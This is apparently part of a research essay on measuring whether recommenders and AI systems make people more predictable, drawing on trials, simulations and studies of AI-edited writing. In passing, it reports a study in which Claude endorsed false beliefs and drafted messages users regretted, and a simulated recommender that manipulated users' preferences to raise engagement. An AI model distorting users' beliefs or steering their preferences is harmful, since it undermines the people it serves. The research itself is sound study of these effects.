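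The method divides cases into bands by one feature and forces the same prediction on every case in a band. After a fixed number of cases, such as 1,000, it swaps the predictions between bands. A lender could approve everyone in one income band and reject everyone in the next, then do the reverse. If the mix of applicants repeatedly shifts in step with the forced predictions, the predictions are probably responsible, because seasons and other outside changes would not follow that pattern.

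In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the method detected strong feedback reliably and weak feedback much less often. When there was no feedback, it raised false alarms in 0 to 20 per cent of runs, depending on the settings. Gower-Winter and colleagues regard this as a good result, although some of these rates are far above the 1 per cent implied by their significance threshold. They also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. The method worked well on two and failed completely on the third, a credit card fraud dataset in which only 0.17 per cent of cases were fraudulent. Nobody has yet tested it on naturally occurring feedback.

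In their other experiments, a standard alarm that responds to rising errors never detected the feedback, because the feedback made the model more accurate. Companies that monitor their models only for deterioration could miss induced predictability for the same reason. The method also became less sensitive when an ordinary predictive model handled some of the cases, since that model had soon changed the mix of cases as far as it could. Likewise, if viewers finished adapting to a recommender years ago, a predictor frozen last January will not become more accurate, however much the recommender changed them. New subscribers, randomly assigned from their first day, would be a better group to study.

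Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, present a simpler test for predictions that affect their own outcomes. They assign each case a yes or no prediction by coin toss, then use a chi-squared test to see whether outcomes differ between the two groups. The coin toss is essential because a competent model gives different predictions to different kinds of people, whose outcomes would differ anyway.

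If p₀ is the probability of a positive outcome after a prediction of no, and p₁ the probability after a prediction of yes, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

N = χ² × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²],

where χ² is the critical value of the test, 3.841 at the usual 5 per cent level. Suppose the video service labels the cycling documentary as one the viewer will probably enjoy or probably won't, choosing the label at random, and that 60 per cent of viewers watch it with the favourable label and 50 per cent with the other. Then

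N = 3.841 × (2.2 − 1.21) / 0.02 = 190.

A careful experimenter would want more people than this. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives the sample size at which perfectly average data would just reach the critical value. Real data vary around the average, so a trial with 190 people in each group would reach significance only about half the time, which means its power is about 50 per cent. The customary 80 per cent power takes about 2.04 times as many people, or 388 in each group. If the label changed viewing by one percentage point instead of ten, from 50 to 51 per cent, the formula would give about 19,200 people in each group, and 80 per cent power would take about 39,200.

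By the same calculation, the final round of the full protocol needs about 470 people in each group to detect a difference between 37 and 46 per cent with 80 per cent power, if each viewer makes one choice from a standard menu. Netflix's trial was thousands of times larger.

Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their test on data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was so small, and clicks so rare, that the test detected it in only 52 per cent of random samples of 100,000 records. Because a position on a page isn't really a prediction, these results are better evidence about the sample sizes needed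 than about the influence of predictions.

The coin-toss test measures one quantity that matters to Russell's argument. In the formula that Tsoy and colleagues used, the difference between outcomes after forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent equals α, which is how strongly a forecast pulls the outcome towards itself. If the two labels work like those forecasts, α is 0.1 in the documentary example. But a label can influence people without making them more predictable. One that raises a viewer's chance of watching from 40 to 50 per cent makes her harder to predict. The test can also miss an influence that raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others, because it compares only the averages.

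### What to monitor when predictions change outcomes

These experiments end with a single comparison, but a company may want to check its predictor continuously. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers an algorithm that predicts which hospital patients will need to return within 30 days. If doctors trust it, they give high-risk patients follow-up appointments, and fewer of those patients return. The algorithm then appears to have become less accurate because the appointments prevented some of the returns it predicted.

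To avoid this error, Feng and colleagues define accuracy separately for each treatment, as how well the algorithm predicts what would happen if every patient had a follow-up appointment, or if none did. They compare three things a hospital could monitor:

- whether the algorithm's yes-or-no predictions are right often enough on average
- whether they are right often enough within chosen groups of patients
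- whether its probabilities are over-confident (more extreme than the true risks) for any group

Each of these can use ordinary records or data from a trial that randomises the treatment. With ordinary records, the hospital has to assume that it has recorded everything that affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome.

The simulations covered 12 ways in which the algorithm could deteriorate. Monitoring that ignored the doctors' reactions sometimes gave the fastest warning and sometimes one of the slowest. Among the methods that accounted for those reactions, checking for over-confidence was consistently the most powerful. Randomised data gave faster warnings only when the change concerned the treatment that doctors rarely chose, because randomisation produced more examples of it.

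An analyst looking for induced predictability would need to reverse the over-confidence check and look for under-confidence. If the frozen predictor gives each viewer in a group a 70 per cent chance of picking the documentary and 85 per cent of them pick it, the predictor is under-confident because their choices have become more certain than it predicted. Under-confidence that grows in the exposed group but not in the holdback group would be evidence of the system's influence. This check would also reveal changes in behaviour that go beyond the model's prediction, which log loss understates.

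Continuous monitoring also needs a stricter threshold than a single test, because checking repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely, just as trying many scores does. Feng and colleagues add up the errors over time and raise an alarm when the total crosses a limit. They set the limit so that the chance of any false alarm over 4,000 patients is 10 per cent.

### Leaks, influenced controls and short trials

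Even a carefully randomised trial is biased if the treatment reaches the holdback group. Viewers in the exposed group tell friends in the holdback group what to watch. People also delete cookies or use several devices, and so move between groups without the experimenter's knowledge. If the true effect is 12 points and a quarter of it leaks into the holdback group, the trial will show an effect of 9 points. Assigning whole towns instead of households would reduce leaks through friends, but the estimate would be less precise because there would be far fewer independent units.

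Recommenders can also carry effects between groups, because the version that serves the holdback group may learn from the exposed group's behaviour. To prevent this, the service can train each version only on its own group's data. But Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, point out that separating the data can make the experiment differ from the system that the company eventually launches. Their paper summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

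A control group free of influence is also hard to find. Subscribers in the holdback group may have used the recommender for years, and they still use other companies' recommenders. Whatever replaces the recommender also affects what they watch. If they get a list of the most popular titles, their viewing will probably become concentrated on hits, which could make them more predictable than the exposed group. The trial would then show a negative effect, even if the deployed system had made people somewhat more predictable than they would be with no recommendations. The trial therefore measures the system's effect relative to a particular alternative, and a service with enough users should try more than one.

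Most trials are also too short to detect slow changes in habits. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a typical trial lasts between three days and three months, though at least seven platforms run some longer ones. Participants thought that effects rarely change direction over time, and in an analysis of 200 Netflix trials, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95 per cent of the time. The size of an effect is less stable. In a trial of audio advertising on the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. When Facebook limited notifications to the more relevant ones, people at first spent less time on the site than the control group, but after a year they spent more.

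Participants said that on social media, a ranking change takes around a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week trial would capture about 28 per cent of it and a 60-day trial about 75 per cent. Nobody knows how long an effect on predictability takes to reach half its final size, but an analyst could repeat the standard menus every few months to see whether the effect is still growing.

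*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses problems with long trials, such as unstable cookies, survivorship bias and spurious trends. Sigerson and colleagues add that the treatment itself usually changes during a long trial. In a holdback like Netflix's, the treatment group gets a series of updates, so the result measures their combined effect. That is acceptable for testing the general claim about learning recommenders, but it doesn't tell a company which update to undo.

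### Who can run these experiments

Users in a holdback group miss whatever benefits the deployed system has. For films the loss is small, and the service can limit it by keeping the group small. If Russell is right, the exposed group bears the greater risk, but its members would have used the system anyway. Randomising predictions is harder to justify, because the service gives some people predictions it has reason to think are wrong. A misleading label on a documentary wastes an evening at worst, but a random prediction about a loan or medical treatment could do serious harm. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be inappropriate to use a predictive model where an effect is too subtle to detect with an ethical number of interventions and no other method can detect it.

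The test also depends on the companies, because only they can assign users to versions, insert standard menus and record what was on each screen. All the large live trials described here come from employees of the companies whose systems they tested. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce, partly because long trials are expensive and companies reserve them for their most important changes. Companies also end trials with very large effects early, so the remaining long trials are not a representative sample.

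Outside researchers could run a small version of the trial with volunteers and their own recommender, but that recommender might influence people differently than a commercial system with millions of users would. It would be better for a company to run the trial while outsiders hold a copy of the frozen predictor and score its predictions. If the company also published cryptographic fingerprints of the predictor, the scoring code and the group assignments before the trial began, anyone with access to those files could later confirm that nobody had altered them. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to supply complete logs.

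## What comparable measurements have found

Nobody appears to have published the complete test on a deployed system, with a frozen predictor, months of later choices and a holdback group. In their work on top-N recommendation, Xu and colleagues noted that "only a tiny amount of work" had studied predictability in recommender systems. Of the two earlier examples, Viadeo's had fixed recommenders but no control group, and Netflix's had a holdback group but no frozen predictor. Most of the other close measurements come from writing, where an old language model is a convenient frozen predictor.

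### Captions written with suggestions

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs, typing on their own touchscreen devices. Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always visible above the keyboard, four with suggestions visible only when the system was confident, and four with none. The suggestions came from a small language model trained on captions of other photographs.

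The researchers called a word predictable if it was among the model's top three guesses before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this rule to every caption, including those written without suggestions. Predictable words made up 55 per cent of the words in captions written without suggestions, 57 per cent with confident suggestions only, and 61 per cent with constant suggestions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between constant suggestions and none runs from 3 to 8 percentage points.

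Most of the rise came from words people left out. With constant suggestions, captions had on average 1.1 fewer unpredictable words but only 0.4 more predictable ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The researchers think someone about to type "green tennis court" may see "tennis" among the suggestions and skip the colour. An exploratory analysis found fewer adjectives, especially colour words, in captions written with constant suggestions.

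Because the same people wrote with and without suggestions, differences between writers can't explain the result. But the model that scored the captions also made the suggestions, so the experiment shows only that people's captions moved towards that model's predictions. The captions might not have been more predictable to a different language model.

The experiment also can't show whether the effect lasts. Everyone saw the photographs in the same order, so for any given photograph, either all or none of the people who captioned it without suggestions had already used them. If the effect did carry over, the six-point difference is an underestimate. Arnold and colleagues do not claim that commercial keyboards have effects of this size. In a doctoral dissertation, Arnold (2020) reports that suggesting whole phrases made writing even more predictable than suggesting single words.

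### GPT-2 as a frozen predictor

In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) asked three current language models to improve each of 300 personal stories, which averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit posts and oral histories. He then measured the perplexity of the originals and the rewrites with a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that had no part in the writing.

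| Text | Average perplexity | Average change in style | Rewrites matched to their originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 22.8 | – | – |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.4 | 17.7 | 0.60 | 14.3% |
| Rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7 | 1.29 | 1.7% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | 1.45 | 1.0% |

The fall from 22.8 to 17.7 equals a drop of about 0.25 in log loss per token (a word or part of a word). The third column averages the changes in 13 features, such as contractions and commas, measured in standard deviations. For the last column, van Nuenen checked whether each rewrite was closer in style to its own original than to any other. Picking an original at random would be right 0.3 per cent of the time.

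GPT-5.4's rewrites lowered perplexity the most but changed style the least, and they were the easiest to trace to their originals. So a text can become much easier to predict word by word and still keep some of its author's style, or lose nearly all of that style while becoming only slightly easier to predict.

The study compares each story with its own rewrite, so differences in topic or in the predictor's age can't explain the fall in perplexity. But a human editor who corrected spelling and split up run-on sentences would probably also lower GPT-2's perplexity, and the study has no human edits for comparison. The largest fall also came from rewrites by a model made by the same company as GPT-2. Scoring the texts with an old model from another company would show whether that matters.

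*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) does include human edits. It compares students' revisions of 86 essays from 2021, made after feedback from an expert, with revisions by three language models given the same drafts and feedback. The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions changed it more and mostly in one direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. Scoring both sets of revisions with GPT-2 would show how much of the fall in perplexity comes from AI and how much from ordinary editing.

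The GPT-2 result applies only to edited text, not to what people later write alone. The people who told the stories took no part in the study, so the rewrites can't have changed them. If someone runs every email through a similar rewriting tool, her emails become easier to predict even if her own drafts stay the same, and the effect ends when she stops using the tool.

### More uniform text, less recognisable authors

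Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, collected 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer science preprints, from 2018 onward. For each month, they calculated how much the complexity of the writing varied from text to text. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this variance fell in all three collections. Among the preprints it was already falling, but it began to fall almost three times as fast.

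The study had no control group because ChatGPT became available to nearly everyone at once. Instead, the researchers tested whether changes in the share of AI-written text, as estimated by a detector, helped predict later changes in variance. These changes were predictive for preprints and Reddit stories, but not for news. The Reddit test is weak because it fits 20 monthly lags to only 83 months of data. A change in who was writing could also have reduced the variance.

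To isolate the effect of editing, Sourati and colleagues had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Variance usually fell, and it halved when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. But it rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

Researchers have also tested whether AI editing makes it harder to infer authors' traits from their writing. They trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, politics and personality, using writing by people whose traits they knew, then applied the same classifiers to AI-edited versions. F1 scores fell by about 6 points out of 100 on average. The score for age group fell from 35.1 to 26.0, barely above the 24.4 expected from guessing. The score for political affiliation fell from 66.4 to 59.1, compared with 49.0 for guessing.

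Together with the GPT-2 scores, this suggests that AI editing can make text more predictable while making its author less predictable. On the same text, a frozen predictor of people's next words could therefore become more accurate while a frozen predictor of their politics becomes less accurate.

However, the classifiers are also frozen. They were trained on unedited writing, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from a mismatch with the edited texts rather than lost information. The errors suggest this, because the classifiers often labeled edited texts by Republicans as the work of Democrats and overestimated authors' ages. A companion classifier trained on edited texts might learn to correct for such shifts.

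Another of their analyses avoids this problem by recalculating the correlations between word use and traits on the edited texts. Some correlations disappeared and others survived. For example, using long words was no longer significantly related to openness to experience, but swearing still was. This suggests that editing does remove some information about authors, though a correlation can stop being significant without falling to zero.

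### Choices made by an AI agent

When an AI agent chooses for someone, the record of that person's choices can change even if the person hasn't. *The Basic B*** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared such choices with people's own. In the first study, for each of 1,000 Facebook users, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages the user already followed. It favoured popular pages more than random picking would, with an effect of 0.21 standard deviations when it had no information about the user and 0.08 when it had a profile. But people choosing between two of their own favourites might also prefer the popular one, which the comparison with random picks doesn't account for.

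The second study compared GPT-5-mini's picks with people's real choices. Each of 348 people picked 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues, one of 150 films, one of 150 books and one of 150 podcasts. The model then picked the same number of items for each person. Without a profile of the person, its picks were much more popular than people's own (by 2.20 standard deviations) but covered a wider range of topics (by 0.29). With a profile based on the person's ChatGPT history, its picks were less popular than the person's own (by 0.74). They were about as varied in topic, but more alike (by 0.18) when measured by their embeddings, which represent each item as a list of numbers. So neither version of the model reduced both distinctiveness and diversity, despite the paper's subtitle.

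Matz and colleagues measured variety, which is a poor substitute for predictability. An agent without a profile gets nearly the same request for every user, so its picks should be easy to predict without personal data, even if they cover many topics. If a video service's logs don't record whether the viewer or her agent picked a title, growing use of agents could change a frozen predictor's accuracy even if viewers haven't changed.

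The second study also included a small randomised test of whether ordering influences people's choices. Participants saw the catalogues in random order, in an order ChatGPT chose without a profile, or in an order it chose with one. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied their choices were. But participants had to pick at least ten items from each catalogue in a single session, which is very different from choosing one film from a home screen every evening for a year.

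### Barriers to changing preferences on Amazon

Among studies of recommenders, the closest to Russell's claim is by Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*. It tests whether Amazon's book recommendations have made preferences harder to change over time. The measure, called Barrier-to-Exit, comes from Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, who describe it as the effort a user needs to make before a system recognises that her preferences have changed. Rystrøm calculated it from ratings of books on Amazon:

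1. For each period, multiply each of a user's star ratings by the book's relevance to a category, such as thrillers, and add up the results. The total stands for her preference for that category.
2. Set limits at two standard deviations above and below her recent average.
3. When her preference goes from above the upper limit to below the lower one, add up its values in between. The sum is the barrier.

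A reader who gives thrillers many middling ratings before dropping them has a higher barrier than one who drops them abruptly. After adjusting for how many books people rated while their tastes were changing, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8 per cent a year between 1998 and 2018, or about 43 per cent in total.

This result covers only 50,626 people, about one in 300 of those in the dataset. To be included, a user needed more than 20 ratings and a preference that crossed both limits. The sample therefore leaves out occasional reviewers and anyone whose preferences never changed, including any people whose tastes Amazon's recommender might have fixed completely.

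The study also had no control group and no record of what Amazon recommended. Few observations come from the early years, which makes the long-term trend less certain. More generous ratings would also raise the barrier, because it is a sum of ratings. Rystrøm acknowledges that the analysis provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

The same data would allow a more direct test. If tastes became harder to change, a model that predicts which genres people rate should lose accuracy more slowly when frozen in 2012 than when frozen in 2002. A slower loss would still not show that the recommender was responsible.

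Studies of real users also disagree about whether recommendations narrow what people consume. Rystrøm reports that Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that the range of films shown to MovieLens users narrowed slightly over time, but less for users who followed the recommendations. Users chose whether to follow them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study in which personalised recommendations led people to listen to more podcasts but a narrower range of them, and another in which two collaborative filtering algorithms made individual customers' purchases more varied.

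### What people write to chatbots

The opening message of a chatbot conversation shows how people write before the chatbot replies. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 139,535 conversations by 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what each user asked for from the wording around the request. Users settled into habitual wording within a handful of conversations, and patterns from their earliest conversations were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became more varied again.

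A frozen predictor that takes a user's past messages as input would probably become more accurate as these habits formed, whether or not the chatbot caused them. Zhu and colleagues had no comparison group and say that their data can't establish causes.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024 and found much less change in individuals than across all users. The complexity of individuals' messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6 to 10 per cent. The corresponding changes across all users were about three times as large, mainly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. An analyst who scored everyone's messages together each month would have mistaken much of this turnover for change in individuals.

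They also examined WildChat, the public collection from which Zhu and colleagues drew their conversations. It contains an unusually large share of very active users, and it identifies people only by IP address, which several people may share. So habits seen in WildChat may not be typical of chatbot users.

### Changed output and changed people

| Study | What it measured | Comparison | Evidence that people changed |
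|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Captions written with suggestions | The same people without suggestions | None after the suggestions stopped |
| van Nuenen | AI-edited stories | The original stories | None |
| Sourati and colleagues | Published and AI-edited text | Original texts, for the edited ones only | Unclear, since published text may be AI-written |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Essays written with AI available | Randomly chosen people without AI | None after AI use stopped |
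| Matz and colleagues | Choices made by AI agents | People's own choices | None |
| Rystrøm | Ratings of books | None | Possible, but cause unknown |
| Zhu and colleagues | Users' opening messages | None | Yes, but cause unknown |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Users' conversations | None | Small changes, cause unknown |

The essays in the table come from a randomised trial in which Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 people access to a language model and the other 45 none. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70 per cent rise in essays that took no side. But participants decided how much to use it, and 12 of the 55 refused to generate any of their essay with it, so the comparison between heavy users and the control group was not randomised.

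The studies with a good comparison measured text or choices produced with AI's help, or by AI alone. The studies that followed the same people over time had no comparison group without the system. The evidence that AI changes output is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes people more predictable.

A longer version of the caption experiment could address both. Researchers would randomly assign people to write with or without suggestions for several weeks, then ask everyone to caption the same new photographs without suggestions. They would score these captions using an old language model that had no part in making the suggestions. If captions by the people who had received suggestions were easier to predict, the suggestions would have changed how people write on their own.

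## Why a rise does not show harm

Suppose a year-long trial with a holdback group and standard menus shows that the video service has made its viewers more predictable. Those viewers could still be better off, worse off or neither. This is easiest to see in medicine, where researchers can count who survives.

### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) study models that predict patients' outcomes to help doctors decide whom to treat. The model stays fixed, so it is both the frozen predictor and the deployed system. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors start using it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before.

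The paper's main example is hypothetical but medically realistic. A hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, and it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model correctly predicts worse survival for them, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now turning away the patients who would benefit and treating those who don't.

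Suppose, for example, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70 per cent of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50 per cent survive with radiotherapy and 30 per cent without it. The model's AUC is 0.60 while the hospital treats everyone and 0.70 once the hospital follows the model. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because more of the patients it ranked lower are dying.

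In a second example, a hospital has never offered a certain treatment. Without it, 50 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 30 per cent of those with fast-growing tumours survive. The hospital then uses the model to offer the treatment to the slow-growing group, whose survival rate rises to 70 per cent. The AUC again rises from 0.60 to 0.70, and the final survival rates are the same as at the first hospital, but here using the model saved lives, whereas at the first hospital it led to more deaths.

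Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC means benefit or harm:

| Outcome predicted | Treated before | Treated now | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Everyone | Those likely to survive | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival | No one | Those likely to survive | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | Everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | No one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

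In every row, treatment changes for only one group of patients. The AUC rises if that group's outcomes move further from the other group's, and falls if they move closer. Suppose doctors start giving a cholesterol-lowering drug to patients the model identifies as at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, their risk falls towards everyone else's, so the model's AUC falls. If the hospital dropped the model because its accuracy fell, it would lose a tool that helps prevent heart attacks.

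The table applies regardless of the model's accuracy before deployment. In the researchers' simulations, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients were harmed, even without extreme treatment effects. The table assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to judge models that hospitals have already adopted without a proper trial. For new models, they want trials that give randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compare how patients fare. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance instead.

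A fixed rule can also hide improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10 per cent. ECMO uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group. Their survival may get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, nobody will find out, because the hospital never tries it on them.

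### When a model stays calibrated

At the first hospital, the model predicted that 50 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 30 per cent did once the hospital followed it, so the model was no longer calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was calibrated before deployment cannot stay calibrated if its use changes outcomes.

The proof, which van Amsterdam and colleagues set out in a 2023 preprint, is short. Let f(x) be the model's prediction for patients with feature x, and let μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) be the true rates of the outcome before and after deployment. If the model is calibrated before, f(x) = μ₀(x). If it is calibrated afterwards, f(x) = μ₁(x), so the two rates are equal. The difference between them is also

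μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) = [π₁(x) − π₀(x)] × (effect of treatment on patients with feature x),

where π is 1 if doctors treat these patients and 0 if they don't. The difference is zero only if the treatment stayed the same or had no effect. In both cases the model was useless for deciding whom to treat.

This argument works only if each kind of patient gets a different prediction. If two kinds get the same prediction, one could gain as much as the other loses, and the model would stay calibrated. A video service's predictor gives the same forecast to many different viewers, so steady calibration there is weaker evidence that nobody has changed. Losing calibration doesn't show harm either, since the model that saved lives at the second hospital also lost calibration.

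### Good and bad reasons for being predictable

Rising accuracy is compatible with both benefit and harm for viewers, as it is for patients, so researchers have to measure separately how people fare. The hospital table itself doesn't apply to viewers, because survival is better than death, whereas watching a documentary is not in itself better or worse than watching a drama.

A viewer may become more predictable because she has found series she likes, learned a skill or formed a useful habit. A child who learns to add, for example, stops guessing at 17 + 25 and gives the same answer every time. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) used rising predictability to measure habit. For each person, they found the circumstances that best predicted a gym visit or a handwash, and counted the habit as formed when predictability levelled off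 at a high value. According to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, the data covered more than 30,000 gym members over four years and more than 3,000 hospital workers over nearly 100 shifts. The gym habit took about six months to form on average, and handwashing took a few weeks. A frozen predictor might well have become more accurate about these people, and few would call that harm.

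But the more predictable gym members also responded less to a programme designed to increase gym visits. Habits make people slower to react when circumstances change, which is a drawback if the habit is bad. *Habits, Quick and Easy* reports that doing something often and in a stable setting predicted how automatic it had become, for smoking as well as for exercise, handwashing and taking medication. A smoker who lights up after every meal is easy to predict but may want to quit. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, cite figures showing that about 70 per cent of smokers want to quit but fewer than one in ten manage it each year.

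Recommenders could make users more predictable in less dramatic but still unwelcome ways. A viewer tired of searching may take whatever comes first. Or the service may steer her towards a kind of programme that keeps her watching, though she would have preferred to spend the evening differently.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

It would also help to see what happens when the service removes the recommender, ask users later what they think of their choices, and measure their welfare directly.

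| Why she is more predictable | If the recommender is removed | Her later judgement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| She found series she likes | She probably looks for them herself | Glad | More enjoyment |
| She formed a useful habit | It mostly continues | Glad | Better health or sleep, for example |
| She learned a skill | She keeps it | Glad | Fewer mistakes, less time wasted |
| She was worn down | She may choose more widely again | Indifferent or regretful | Less enjoyment per hour |
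| She was steered | The new taste may last | Regretful, or unaware | Possibly worse |

These are only likely patterns, and no column is enough by itself. Removing the recommender shows whether an effect lasts, but good and bad habits can both last. A more informative test would be whether, among people who say they want to change a habit, those who had used the recommender find it harder than those in the holdback group.

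Users' own judgement is a better guide to harm than the model's accuracy. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting to keep scrolling, and second-order desires, such as wishing one didn't want to. Brown argues that recommenders learn mostly from behaviour, which reveals little about second-order desires. A frozen predictor has the same limitation. Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves by making them question who they are, so a viewer's choices might become steadier because she has worked out what she cares about. But if she doesn't know why the service recommended something, she may draw the wrong conclusion about herself, and her later judgement would then partly reflect the recommender's influence.

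The timing and form of the question matter, because immediate approval is a poor sign that an influence is harmless. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average.

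Later regret is more informative, but people don't always feel it. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users had adopted false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most still held them. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, so they probably missed some. But a survey months later would also miss people who never realised anything had gone wrong.

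Welfare measures help with those cases. *Identifying App-Based Meditation Habits and the Associated Mental Health Benefits* found that people who used a meditation app at similar times on consecutive days had greater odds of reporting better mental health. More predictable behaviour went with a better outcome, but the study was observational, and people who are feeling better may find it easier to keep to a routine. A holdback group would rule out that explanation. A video service could ask both groups about sleep, mood and satisfaction with how they spend their time, and report the differences alongside the change in predictability.

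### Comparing preferences with a trusted baseline

All this evidence arrives after people have used the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating a recommender's effect on preferences before launch. Russell is one of the co-authors. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on logs of what people saw and chose, so that it infers their preferences and how these change.
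2. Use the model to simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", which are changes in preferences that the designers already trust.

If xₜ is the item a person picks at time t, uₜ her preferences under the new recommender and sₜ her preferences under the safe shift, the distance between the two is

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ],

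where each product is the value of the item to someone with those preferences. D is large if people like what they pick only because the recommender has changed them.

Carroll and colleagues try two baselines. One is the person's initial preferences. The other, which they call natural shifts, is the preferences she would develop if the recommender showed her random items.

The test of the method used simulated users, who chose less randomly if they held certain preferences. A recommender could therefore get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences, which is the incentive Russell described. The table shows the value of users' picks, judged by three sets of preferences. The short-sighted recommender maximised immediate engagement, and the far-sighted ones used reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement over time.

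| Preferences used to judge the picks | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender scored highest when its users' picks were judged by the preferences it had created, but those picks would have been worth nothing to the users by their initial preferences. Adding a penalty for departing from the baselines cut its engagement by 30 per cent and greatly improved its scores on the other two measures. Part of this improvement was inevitable, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum of the same three scores.

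Those figures assume full knowledge of how users' preferences change. When the researchers learned this from logs instead, they still ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the unpenalised one, estimating its total across the three measures at 7.2 when it was 3.4. The method also needs a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. Because the researchers designed the simulation so that a far-sighted recommender would manipulate people, it doesn't show that real recommenders do.

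The results also depend on the baseline. In the simulation, users who saw random items drifted in the opposite direction from those who used the other recommenders, so random items changed people too. Calling that change natural is a judgement. A viewer who discovers cycling films through the recommender and is glad of it has departed from both baselines. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, that the method will penalise some harmless recommenders, and that a system shouldn't try to keep preferences static. Still, the method tracks where preferences are going, which a frozen predictor's score doesn't. There would be more reason to investigate a rise in predictability if it came with a large departure from several reasonable baselines.

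### If operators are penalised for a rise

A regulator that fined a service whenever a frozen predictor became more accurate would punish the service for helping people find what they like and give it a reason to manipulate the score.

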